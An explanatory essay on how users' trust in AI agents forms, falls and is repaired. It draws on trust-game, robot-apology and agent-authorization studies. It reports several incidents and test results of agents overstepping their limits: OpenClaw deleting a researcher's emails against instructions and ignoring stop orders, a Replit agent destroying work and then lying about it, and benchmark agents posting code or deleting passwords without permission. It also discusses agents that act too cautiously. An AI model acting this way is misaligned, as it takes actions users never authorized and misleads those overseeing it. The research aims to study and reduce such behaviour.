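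The running score also shows why high initial trust can be fragile. A new user who has read only the advertising might start with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1. This user's trust is 0.90, the same as that of a user who has seen eight successes. A single failure lowers the new user's trust to about 0.23 and the experienced user's to 0.69, because the new user's totals contain so little experience.

It can also explain part of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. Suppose trust starts at 0.90 for an algorithm and 0.60 for a person, with totals that add up to 10 in each case. The same failure lowers trust in the algorithm by 0.21, to 0.69, and trust in the person by 0.14, to 0.46. High expectations alone therefore produce a steeper fall, but the algorithm is still well ahead. Something else must make people switch to the human, such as a heavier penalty for the algorithm's mistakes or the hope of a perfect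 answer.

If a failure always counts triple, the score settles below the agent's true success rate. For an agent that gets 95% of errands right, it would settle near 0.86. A user who treats that number as a success rate has badly calibrated trust, meaning trust that doesn't match how well the agent performs. But the extra weight may be how people allow for the harm mistakes do. If a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, the score settles above 0.50 exactly when delegating is worthwhile on average.

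The order of events is harder to explain with the running score. Lockey and colleagues cite evidence that a failure early in someone's experience may damage trust more than a later one. In the running score, an early failure does cause a larger drop, from 0.50 to 0.20 if it comes first. But eight successes afterwards bring trust to 0.69, the same as if the failure had come after them. A real user whose trust has fallen to 0.20 might cancel the subscription before the agent has those eight successes.

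Nobody can observe trust directly, so Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's model, OPTIMo (2015), treats a supervisor's trust in a robot as a hidden quantity and estimates it from moment to moment. It uses the robot's recent performance, which should change trust, and the supervisor's behavior, since someone who keeps taking over the controls probably trusts the robot less. Occasional ratings from the supervisor help correct the estimate. OPTIMo produces a range of likely trust levels for each person instead of a single number.

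A provider could use the same reasoning when a customer starts rewriting the agent's drafts or withdraws a permission. It would learn much less from a customer who does nothing. A robot's supervisor watches the screen and can step in at once, but a quiet customer may be satisfied or may not know that the agent has acted.

### Twenty rounds with the same partner

Forecasting errors and faulty drones are failures of ability. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) studied partners who could keep a player's money. They had 148 people play 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners, some labeled human and some labeled AI. A program decided whether a partner repaid an investment, with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Participants didn't know these probabilities and had to learn from experience.

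Participants were at first equally willing to invest with human and AI partners, but as the rounds went on, they invested more often with the AI. The difference arose because they were less likely to stop investing with an AI partner than with a human one after losing money. After a success, they treated the two alike. Investment in human partners fell more steeply when those partners rarely repaid, but the repayment rate did not significantly affect how investment in AI partners changed over the rounds.

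Tan and colleagues then fitted a reinforcement learning model, which describes how people learn from rewards. In its usual form, it works like this:

new expectation = old expectation + k × (result − old expectation)

The learning rate k is the share of each surprise that a person adds to their expectation, and it can differ for good and bad surprises. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a player expects 0.9 and gets nothing. The expectation falls to 0.63 with a learning rate of 0.3, but only to 0.81 with a rate of 0.1. Participants had a lower learning rate for losses with AI partners than with human ones, but a similar rate for gains and similar initial expectations. Their expectations would therefore fall less after a failure by an AI partner than after the same failure by a human one.

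That is the opposite of what algorithm aversion would predict. A plausible reason is that people see a person who keeps the money as a cheat but put the same behavior by a program down to bad luck. Schniter and colleagues' participants were likewise angrier at a person than at a robot over the same kind of loss. If so, people may forgive disloyalty more readily in software and incompetence more readily in other people. This is a guess, since no experiment here tests both kinds of failure in the same setting. It does fit Kormylo's finding that a warning about deliberate over-investing put people off a human adviser but not an algorithm.

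Tan and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is more resilient, but their results could also reflect more random choices. Participants' choices depended less closely on the returns they expected when their partner was an AI, which the researchers interpret as exploration. Someone who invests partly at random will keep investing longer with a partner that repays one time in four than someone who closely follows expected returns.

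### Errors that are rare, costly and discovered late

In the drone missions, the forecasting tasks and the repeated game, people learned quickly whether things had gone well, but an agent's user often sees only a message saying the task is done. Suppose an agent reports finishing 40 errands and all of them look fine, so the running score is 0.98. Then a bank statement shows that the user is still being charged for four of the subscriptions the agent was supposed to cancel.

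The right response is to change the record to 36 successes and 4 failures, which gives a score of 0.74. A user who treats the discovery as one unpleasant event would lower the score only to 0.91. Even 0.74 assumes that the other 36 errands went well, which the user now has good reason to doubt, and the score cannot record an outcome as unknown. The user may also have given the agent more freedom because of those early successes, so the discovery comes when more is at stake.

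A single weight for failures is also too crude, because it counts a typing error in a birthday message the same as a home address sent to a stranger. A larger weight for serious harm would help, but some failures also reveal a risk that the user had never thought of and so could not have been counting. The buyer's arrival at Matt Robb's house showed that an agent handling messages might invite somebody round at all. It is also unclear how to count an action that turned out well but that the user had never approved.

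Personal experience is the worst guide to rare failures, because it may never reveal them. Suppose each errand saves a user $5 worth of time, and a serious failure costs $2,000. Delegating pays only if serious failures happen less than about once in 400 errands. To be reasonably sure of that from experience alone, the user would need about 1,200 errands without a serious failure, since an agent that failed once in 400 would still have about a 5% chance of completing that many without one. At three errands a day, this takes more than a year, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then.

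## Apologies, explanations and the recovery of trust

In the running score, only further successes can restore trust after a failure. But someone who has let a friend down will usually also apologize, explain, or deny having done it. Researchers call anything a person says or does to restore trust after a trust violation "trust repair".

### Apology and denial between people

Early studies disagreed about whether an apology repairs trust better than a denial. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested the idea that the answer depends on what the person did wrong. In the study, 200 students, most of them in graduate business courses, played a manager at an accounting firm and watched a video of a job interview. The recruiter says that the applicant's references accuse her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In some versions she does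 this because she doesn't know the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and in others she does it on purpose (a failure of integrity). The applicant then either apologizes, taking the blame and saying it won't happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics.

In a pilot study, another 71 students rated the applicant just before the accusation and again just after it, before she could answer. The table shows how willing students were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

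| Accusation | Before it | Just after it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| She broke the rules on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

The apology worked slightly better than the denial when the accusation was ignorance, but the denial worked clearly better when the accusation was dishonesty. Neither fully restored trust. Apologizing for ignorance won back about 64% of the lost willingness to hire, and denying dishonesty won back about 86%, although these figures compare different groups of students. Fuoli et al., who study how companies respond to accusations, report that later experiments on trust between people found the same pattern.

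Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people conclude from a single act. A good accountant can have a bad day, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest accountant never cheats, so one act of cheating is strong evidence of dishonesty. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the applicant is incompetent and a 10% chance that she is dishonest. If incompetent accountants make a certain mistake three times as often as competent ones, learning of one such mistake raises the 10% to 25%. If dishonest accountants cheat a hundred times as often as honest ones, learning of one act of cheating raises it to about 92%. (These numbers are invented.)

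An apology admits guilt, but it also signals that the person means to do better. After a mistake, the admission does little damage and the promise is believable. After cheating, the admission does serious damage, and later good behavior proves little because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports that saying nothing works poorly in both cases, because it neither disputes the guilt nor promises improvement.

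A denial looks much worse once it is shown to be false. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 444 students, who also read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. When the ruling confirmed that she had cheated, willingness to hire her was 4.07 if she had apologized and 2.82 if she had denied it. Oddly, students rated her integrity about equally low either way, even though the denial was a lie.

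The version with a ruling is probably the better guide to AI agents, because an agent's actions usually leave a record. A user who can open the sent folder or the activity log will often discover a false denial. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that a coding agent made by Replit destroyed some of a company's work in 2025, then hid it and lied about it.

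### Robots that say sorry

Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, studied how machines can repair trust in simulated military missions. In one experiment, 66 people, mostly students, returned to a base camp with a robot that warned them about enemies. Halfway there, the robot reported that it detected nobody, and then an enemy appeared. The robot always admitted that its advice had been wrong. For some participants it added an explanation (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), for some "I am really sorry", and for some both.

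Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 4.44, recovering about two-fifths of the loss. The recovery was statistically significant only among people who heard both the regret and the explanation, and was borderline among those who heard the regret alone. Kox concludes that expressing regret was crucial.

I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The people who heard both additions had lost more trust before the robot apologized, so they had more to regain, and they still ended up trusting it less than those who heard neither. The wording also did not significantly affect whether people expected to follow the robot's next piece of advice. Their average willingness to follow it fell from 6.09 before the failure to 4.43 after the robot's message. An apology may therefore improve what people say about a machine without making them more willing to depend on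 it.

The effect of an apology also depends on who hears it. Kox showed 64 civilians and 65 soldiers videos of a house search in which a drone failed to warn of a hazard. An apology with an explanation helped trust recover among the civilians but not among the soldiers. Some soldiers said afterwards that admitting a misjudgment is acceptable in the Dutch military, but saying sorry is extremely rare.

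Civilians and soldiers both trusted the drone more when it stated, before anything went wrong, how certain it was. Among civilians, this also reduced the loss of trust after the failure. In another of Kox's experiments, a robot detected that a river had dried up and took a faster route than the one planned. Trust held steady when the robot gave regular updates and explained the change, but fell when it didn't. A proactive agent may do more for trust by explaining its actions promptly than by apologizing later.

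### Mistakes and choices

Kox also tested whether people forgive a machine's mistakes more readily than its choices. Forty-four students each went on two missions with a partner, either a robot or a human soldier, who led them close to an explosive. The partner explained on one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the danger, and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

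After the explosion, ratings of the partner's benevolence were a little over 3 out of 5. The explanation about the sensor raised them to their original level of 3.8, whereas the explanation about the route lowered them further, to 2.7. Ratings of ability partly recovered after either explanation. The results were similar for the robot and the human, although 22 people per partner is too few to rule out a modest difference. The explanation about the sensor also began with "I failed to advise you correctly", an admission missing from the other explanation, and this may have restored some of the trust.

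These results suggest that the distinction between failing and choosing carries over to machines, but it is less clear that the advice about apology and denial does. Kox cites a 2019 study in which Sebo and colleagues found that a robot's apologies worked best after failures of competence and its denials after failures of integrity, as with people. But Kox also cites a 2022 study in which Perkins and colleagues found the opposite.

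If customers forgive mistakes more easily than deliberate choices, providers have a reason to describe an agent's choices as mistakes. If an agent steers customers toward hotels that pay commission, apologizing for a bug in the ranking would probably repair more trust than admitting that the steering was deliberate. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem among people, since the same faulty tax return could look like ignorance or fraud depending on how somebody described it.

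In all these experiments, the machine failed only once per mission, but an agent can make the same mistake every week. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, participants worked with a robot that kept making errors and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials worked worst. The incomplete recovery makes sense, because each new error is evidence that the robot hasn't improved since its last apology.

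### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to her email. Her job is to make sure AI systems do what people intend. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting messages in bulk.

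Futurism's *Safety Last* reproduces part of the exchange. Yue wrote "Do not do that" and then "Stop don't do anything", but the agent continued with its plan to clear out everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on and shut it down. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it "reportedly tried" to delete them.

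Yue traced the failure to compaction, which OpenClaw uses to handle long tasks. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. When the window fills up, OpenClaw condenses the earlier text. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a photo as a JPEG, which discards some of the detail. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the condensed text left out her instruction to wait.

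According to this explanation, the agent failed in ability, not integrity. But a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop, which would seem defiant in a person. The reason may have been how Yue worded those orders. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her about OpenClaw's built-in stop command, which responds to a plain "stop", but her messages contained other words as well. If so, the command worked only for people who knew exactly what to type.

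When Yue asked what had happened, the agent replied that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. According to Windows Central, it told her she was right to be upset and said it had saved a permanent rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. It ended with "I'm sorry" and "It won't happen again."

### What an agent's apology is worth

This is a good apology because it admits the violation, expresses regret and promises to change. Kim and colleagues' results also favor apologizing for a failure of competence. But the apology may not have given Yue much reason to trust the agent again.

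The admission was useful because users need to know what an agent has done before they can fix it, but it is much less reliable as an account of the cause. Yue's question had put the instruction back into the conversation, so the model could "remember" it then whether or not it had been available during the deletions. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its own behavior from the conversation alone. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, wants audits that trace an agent's actions from end to end. Such an audit would be better evidence than the agent's confession.

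A person's regret helps others predict their behavior because regret is unpleasant. Someone who feels awful about missing a friend's wedding has a reason not to miss the next one, and apologizing may also hurt their pride. As far as anyone can tell, an AI agent has no such reason to change, and apologizing doesn't hurt its pride. An apology is evidence of change only if it is more likely when something has changed than when nothing has. Kox notes that ChatGPT apologizes when its answer doesn't satisfy the user. If a model apologizes after every complaint, its apology isn't evidence of what it will do next.

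The promise depends on the agent's memory. If the promise exists only in the conversation, the next compaction can remove it, as an earlier one removed the original instruction. A person may also forget a promise, but rarely because of how much they have read since making it.

OpenClaw went further than a promise by saving the rule in a memory file. Tom's Hardware explains that such a file survives compaction, so the rule should still be there in the next long session. Yue could also open the file and check. But a saved rule is only an instruction, and the model may fail to follow it, or another instruction may conflict with it. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she wasn't sure she had found them all.

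A changed permission or a software fix is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the model remembering or meaning anything.

| Response to the deleted emails | What it changes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It won't happen again" | Only the conversation | Compaction removes the promise |
| A rule saved in the memory file | What the agent reads in later sessions | The model doesn't follow the rule |
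| Withdrawing permission to delete | What the email account lets the agent do | The agent does some other kind of harm |
| Software that holds each deletion for approval | What happens when the agent tries to delete | The software has a bug, or the user approves without reading |

Yue could test in a minute whether the agent has lost permission to delete email, by telling it to delete a worthless message and seeing whether the account blocks the deletion. Customers would find it harder to test a fix to compaction, because they would need to fill the context window and then check whether their instructions survived. A provider could run that test many times and publish the results.

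A proven fix also justifies a faster recovery of trust than an apology does. In the running score, a user whose trust stood at 0.90 needed 27 further successes to make up for one failure. If a fix makes that failure impossible, the user can remove it from the totals and go straight back to 0.90. An apology by itself gives no reason to change the totals, so if it raises trust, the user's trust becomes less well calibrated. Kox says that losing trust can be a sensible response to poor performance, but is concerned mainly with cases where people trust an agent less than it deserves.

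However, a fix justifies trust only in the behavior it covers. Blocking deletions would protect Yue's emails, but compaction could still remove an instruction not to reply to a particular person. The incident gave her reason to doubt any limit she had set only in conversation, including those the agent had respected so far. Its weeks of good behavior on the test inbox were little reassurance, because that inbox had been too small to trigger compaction.

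## Unrequested and unauthorized actions

OpenClaw deleted emails from Summer Yue's inbox after she had told it not to. If they had all been junk, she would have lost nothing, but the agent would still have gone against her instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar case. Emily asks her agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She checks immediately and finds that the deleted emails were only promotions.

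This errand gave Emily a reason to trust her agent with more work, because it is good at recognizing unimportant email, but also a reason to trust it with less, because it doesn't wait for permission. A running score of good and bad outcomes would count the errand as a success and leave out the second reason.

### Initiative between people

Employers generally value initiative. *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) summarizes research on proactive employees, who act early to prevent problems without waiting for instructions. Proactive behavior is associated with better individual and team performance, and it helps build trust among coworkers.

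People usually welcome help they have asked for, but unrequested help can feel intrusive, according to the research that Harari and Amir (2025) review in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. People are less likely to feel grateful for such help, and it can make them doubt their own competence, especially when the helper has higher status. They may then think less of the helper and refuse help that would have been useful.

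These findings are easier to reconcile if we ask whose work it is. An office assistant who orders printer paper before it runs out is showing initiative in their own job. An assistant who rewrites a colleague's presentation overnight has taken over the colleague's work and implied that it wasn't good enough.

Help can also take away a choice. Psychologists call the resistance people feel when they think they are losing a freedom "reactance". Someone who would happily have gone to a dinner may resent an assistant for accepting the invitation without asking, and may even want to stay home.

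Employers most welcome a human assistant's initiative when the task is already part of the assistant's job and they would almost certainly agree with the decision or could easily reverse it. If an airline cancels a flight, a good assistant reserves a seat on the next one, as long as the reservation can be canceled for free. But the assistant would ask before resigning from a committee on the employer's behalf, even if the employer had often complained about it. Urgency can also justify acting without permission. A neighbor with a spare key should go in if water is running out under the front door, even if nobody answers the phone.

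Human assistants can do more without asking as they get to know an employer, because the two have settled similar questions before, whereas an AI agent and a new user have settled almost no such questions.

### When the helper is an AI system

Harari and Amir tested whether unrequested help from AI is unwelcome in the same way as unrequested help from a person. In their first experiment, 761 working adults imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, while others imagined a message popping up to offer it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Participants then rated how threatening the help was, for instance whether it made them question their competence.

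Participants found unrequested help about equally threatening from Taylor and ChatGPT (average threat ratings of 2.83 and 2.70), but they found requested help more threatening from ChatGPT (2.37, compared with 1.83 for Taylor). Harari and Amir suggest that give-and-take between colleagues makes requested help more comfortable, and that this doesn't extend to AI. Participants were also about as willing to accept Taylor's unrequested help as ChatGPT's requested help.

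In the second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI assistant built into their presentation software. The assistant either helped when asked, offered to help and waited for an answer, or produced a draft uninvited. Workers found both the offer and the uninvited draft more threatening than requested help (2.93 and 2.84, compared with 2.47), but the offer and the uninvited draft did not differ significantly.

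Users may still care whether an agent asks first. They could delete the uninvited draft before anyone else saw it, so their reactions to it show how people feel about receiving help, but not how they feel when an agent commits them to something. A presentation also reflects on the person who gives it. Few people take pride in monitoring the price of a television they have already bought, so they may be much happier to have an agent find them a refund.

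Kraus and colleagues distinguish four levels of initiative in a conversational assistant: none, notification, suggestion and intervention. If a gas bill is due, an assistant at the notification level mentions it, one at the suggestion level proposes paying it, and one at the intervention level pays it.

*Does It Affect You?* (2022) compared these levels in a tutoring robot and found that learners' trust grew at every level except intervention. This evidence is weak because only ten people received suggestions, and the researchers compared people's general tendency to trust before the session with their trust in the robot after it. The final ratings did not clearly differ between levels.

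Who starts the delegation may also matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) summarizes 2024 research by Adam, Lins and colleagues, which found that people tend to feel more in control and more satisfied when they choose to hand over a task than when the technology initiates the handover. A handover initiated by the technology can provoke reactance, which is resistance to a perceived loss of freedom. A customer who would be content to let an agent pay all their bills may therefore still object if it starts paying them without being asked.

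### What authorization covers

Unrequested work can be within a user's authorization, and requested work can go beyond it.

| | Within the user's authorization | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested work | The agent sends the replies that the bicycle seller asked for | The agent books a $190 room after the traveler approved one at $150 |
| Unrequested work | The agent notices a price drop and asks before claiming the refund | The agent cancels a gym membership because the user rarely goes |

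Zhang and colleagues test whether agents stay within their authorization by specifying, for each errand, the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions are unauthorized. In one errand, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the answer, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, although the user had only given it permission to read the forum.

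Access is different from authorization. A cleaner with a key to the house can open every drawer but doesn't have permission to read the letters inside. Similarly, connecting an account determines what an agent can do, but it is little evidence of what the user wants it to do.

People can disagree about the limits of an instruction even when they know all the facts. In another errand, the user asks an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent adds the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, whereas the AI model judging the results classified the additions as useful context. Both views are reasonable. Their verdicts matched on 97 of the 100 runs they both judged, but Zhang and colleagues had defined the forbidden actions in advance, which real users rarely do.

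In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, good work is evidence of ability, while staying within an authorization looks more like evidence of integrity. But an agent can also exceed its authorization because it lacks ability, as OpenClaw apparently did when it lost Yue's instruction. Either way, a user deciding what to delegate next needs to know whether the agent will stop where it should.

### Correct results without approval

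Oh and colleagues studied what happens to trust when an agent gets the right result but ignores the user's wishes about approval. Their 30 participants, mostly students, read four logs, each describing a week of an agent's work, and imagined being its user. The results were always correct. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after Days 2, 4 and 7.

In one log, a user taking a language class lets an agent add 15-minute review sessions to a calendar but tells it to always get confirmation first. On Day 2, the agent proposes a session on ordering in a café and adds it after the user agrees. The user repeats the rule on Day 3. On Day 4, the agent adds a session on asking for directions, sets a reminder, and only then tells the user. The slot was free, and the session was much like the one the user had approved on Day 2.

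On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had followed the user's approval preference departed from it, and rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went back to following it. When a single departure came between two correct actions, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One participant pointed out that there was no guarantee the agent wouldn't depart from the preference again.

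A running score based on results alone would have kept rising, because the work was correct every time.

Participants also seem to have cared about the user's instruction, not just about how they would have liked the task handled. When they chose between two agents that did equally good work, they picked the one that followed the user's preference 85.7% of the time if they shared that preference and 90.6% of the time if they didn't.

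An agent can also depart from a user's preference by asking for approval after the user has told it to go ahead. One participant stopped trusting an agent that did this twice, but people seem to mind it less than unapproved actions. Oh and colleagues had participants choose between an agent that followed the user's preference but left out a detail, and one that did complete work but ignored the preference. When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that asked in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the agent to act alone, they chose the one that did in only 15.0% of comparisons, and otherwise preferred complete work with an unnecessary question. That seems sensible, since an unnecessary question usually takes a few seconds, whereas an unapproved action may be impossible to undo.

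The study measured what people thought about somebody else's calendar, and it covered only a week. The breach was also unusually clear, because the user had repeated the rule the day before. Robb's permission was much vaguer, and people might judge an agent less harshly for misreading it. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react to plain disobedience than to a wrong guess about what the user allowed.

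### The email that nobody previewed

Pochampally and colleagues had twenty computer science students complete five errands with OpenClaw, a real AI agent, using invented documents and a test email account. After each errand, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how successful it had been, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

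| Errand | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out on every measure in the table. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The stakes alone can't explain this, because Pochampally and colleagues considered the file check the errand with the highest stakes. A student could lose a grade by submitting the wrong version. But the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The students seem to have been comfortable with advice about something important, as long as they took the final step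 themselves.

They also did not report a significantly greater need to supervise the agent or verify its work on the email than on the other errands. If they had mainly doubted its writing, they should have wanted to check it more, but instead they wanted a chance to say no. With only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the supervision and verification ratings.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a user regrets that an agent acted without approval, even though the result was good. One student thought OpenClaw had done a good job with the email but that letting it send one without a check was risky.

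At least one student had explicitly told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written. This student still thought a safeguard should have held the email until a person had reviewed it, in case there was something to add or remove.

That complaint could mean two things. "Send it" may have carried an unspoken condition, as it often does when a manager asks an assistant to prepare a letter and get it out today. If so, the agent exceeded its authorization, and the student had reason to resent it. Or the student may have given full permission and later regretted that decision, much as people regret emails they have sent themselves, in which case the agent did as it was told. The wish for approval would be high in both cases, so the rating can't show which was more common.

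The experiment also can't show which feature of the email caused the reaction. Sending it was irreversible, it reached another person, and it could affect how a professor saw the student. The errands came in the same order for everyone, with the email second, so it was also the first time the students saw the agent act on the outside world. They rated the email less successful than any other errand. This is a problem for an idea that assumes a good result, because some of the lost trust may simply reflect a mediocre email.

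A better test would have an agent send good and bad emails, with and without asking, and let some of the students unsend them. If students objected to an email sent without asking, even when it was good and they could unsend it, the lack of approval would be the most likely reason. Without such a test, the study is good evidence that people want to approve some actions in advance, but weaker evidence about which ones.

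### Regret and surprise

Delegation regret resembles automation surprise, which Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied in aviation. Pilots were surprised and confused when cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected. According to Pochampally and colleagues, a surprised user doesn't understand what the system did or why, whereas a user with delegation regret understands both and still wishes the system had asked.

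An explanation helps more when an action surprises someone than when they regret it. A pilot who wonders why the aircraft is climbing may only need to learn that the system is following an altitude someone entered earlier. But a student whose email has already been sent knows what happened, and an explanation cannot restore the chance to change it.

Delegation regret and automation surprise can be hard to tell apart. When OpenClaw planned the students' schedules, it also saved a file to their folder, which surprised 8 of the 20. Pochampally and colleagues treat this as delegation regret too, but one student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file. Telling that student where it was would probably have been enough, so the case looks closer to automation surprise.

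Robb's experience began as a surprise. If he had been at home and had sold the item for a good price, he might still have felt delegation regret, wishing that Muse had asked before giving out his address.

### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authorization and turned them into 286 test errands, ranging from shopping and travel to health care. They tested four AI models in three software frameworks, with each model set to low or high reasoning. The agents could always complete the errand without overstepping, and they could consult a simulated user, who would refuse the unauthorized action if they proposed it.

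The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, framework and reasoning to 26.6% for the worst. Customers' own agents will probably overstep less often, because every test put some pressure on the agent to go too far, though the pressure was often ordinary. Some agents had an old instruction that no longer applied, and others could save time with a forbidden shortcut. In some tests, the agent had so much to read that it could lose track of a limit set early on, as seems to have happened with Yue's inbox.

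In other tests, a malicious message told the agent to do something unauthorized or forged permission for it. In matched pairs of errands, agents overstepped less often in response to these messages (17.6%) than under ordinary pressure (23.5%). An agent that resists fraud may therefore still overstep when nobody is trying to deceive it.

Agents overstepped their authorization about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%) as in those they didn't (about 20%). Combinations that completed more errands did not overstep less often. GLM 5.3, for example, completed about 95% of its errands but had the three highest rates of completing an errand while exceeding its authorization.

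More reasoning didn't help overall either. The rate was 19.3% with little reasoning and 19.1% with a lot. Oh and colleagues found something similar when they raised one model's reasoning from none to the highest setting. Its score for useful work rose from 50 to 59 out of 100, but its match with users' preferences about when to act alone rose only from 51% to 54%.

Emily would therefore do better to track separately how well her agent sorts email and whether it waits for permission when it should. A good sorting record might justify letting it recommend deletions for the whole inbox, but only a good record of waiting for permission could justify letting it delete anything.

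Checking for harm would not be enough to fill in the second record. Zhang and colleagues compared matched errands and found that agents overstepped in 17.9% of those where doing so caused direct harm and 20.8% of those where it did not, which is not a significant difference. An agent that has overstepped harmlessly several times may have avoided harm only by luck, and the user has little reason to think it would have stopped if the stakes had been higher.

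The product built around a model can greatly affect how often an agent oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that contained some junk and the only copy of a set of passwords. In that example, three of the four products deleted the passwords along with the junk. Across the study, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, in the product that pauses to ask whether to continue, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in the more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product. So a customer who has seen a model respect limits in one product has learned little about how it will behave in another.

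*SNARE* (2026), another test of programming agents, found that the agents took unauthorized extra actions on 19.51% of innocent jobs. This is very close to the figure from Zhang and colleagues, but probably by coincidence, because *SNARE* was designed to find situations that provoke such behavior.

Stating clearly what an agent may do seems to greatly reduce overstepping. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when requests explicitly stated the permitted scope, but did so 17.1% of the time when that statement was removed from otherwise identical requests. However, users can only state the limits they think of, and even a stated limit can fail if the agent loses the instruction, as Yue's agent did.

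### Agents that do too little

Agents can also be too cautious. In simulations by Oh and colleagues, even the best of the 23 combinations of model and software matched the user's preferred intervention depth in only 54% of tasks. When the user wanted the agent to execute a task by itself, the agent made no valid attempt 77% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the test, the figure was 46%. Some of these failures must reflect a lack of ability, since the test included very small models. But the agents were also better at matching the preferences of users who wanted to review things than those of users who wanted to delegate.

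This is consistent with the evidence of overstepping. Zhang and colleagues designed situations in which an agent might do too much, while many of the tasks in the simulations called for it to do more than the user had literally requested. The same agent could easily keep asking about groceries it has permission to buy and then post in a forum it was only supposed to read. Making it more cautious in every situation would reduce overstepping but lead to more unnecessary questions.

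A provider that uses AI models to evaluate its agent may not notice either problem. Oh and colleagues asked two models to rate how much a user would trust each agent. The ratings correlated fairly strongly with the quality of the work (0.70), but much less with whether the agent had acted at the preferred depth (0.23). Human participants gave much more weight to the depth of action. An agent developed to score well on such ratings could become better at its work without becoming any better at waiting for permission.

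Zhang and colleagues found that agents consulted the simulated user before completing the errand in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. A difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the framework, the amount of reasoning and the type of errand. Asking may not have caused all of it, since agents might ask more often on errands where they were less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user also answered every question, knew exactly which actions were off limits, and had instructions to refuse them every time. A real user who gets many questions a day may not read them all.

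## Asking for permission and whether users check

A permission prompt can stop a bad action only if the user reads it and says no. But reading every prompt carefully takes away much of the benefit of having an agent. Users can reasonably read less if their agent is very reliable, but they have to judge how reliable it is.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches how well the agent performs the task at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when people trust automation more than its capabilities justify, and distrust when they trust it less.

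Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew didn't step in while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For distrust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit of automation.

A user's trust can match an agent's average accuracy and still be wrong for individual tasks. Suppose an agent gets 98% of grocery orders right but only 82% of insurance forms. A user who gives it equal numbers of each, and expects 90% from both, will check the groceries too much and the forms too little. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting each function according to how well it works. Trust also needs temporal specificity, which means adjusting when the agent's reliability changes, such as when a shop redesigns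 its website and the agent starts ordering the wrong sizes.

Lee and See's other requirement is resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies between better and worse automation. A person's trust has poor resolution if they rely almost equally on an agent that fails one time in 100 and one that fails one time in five.

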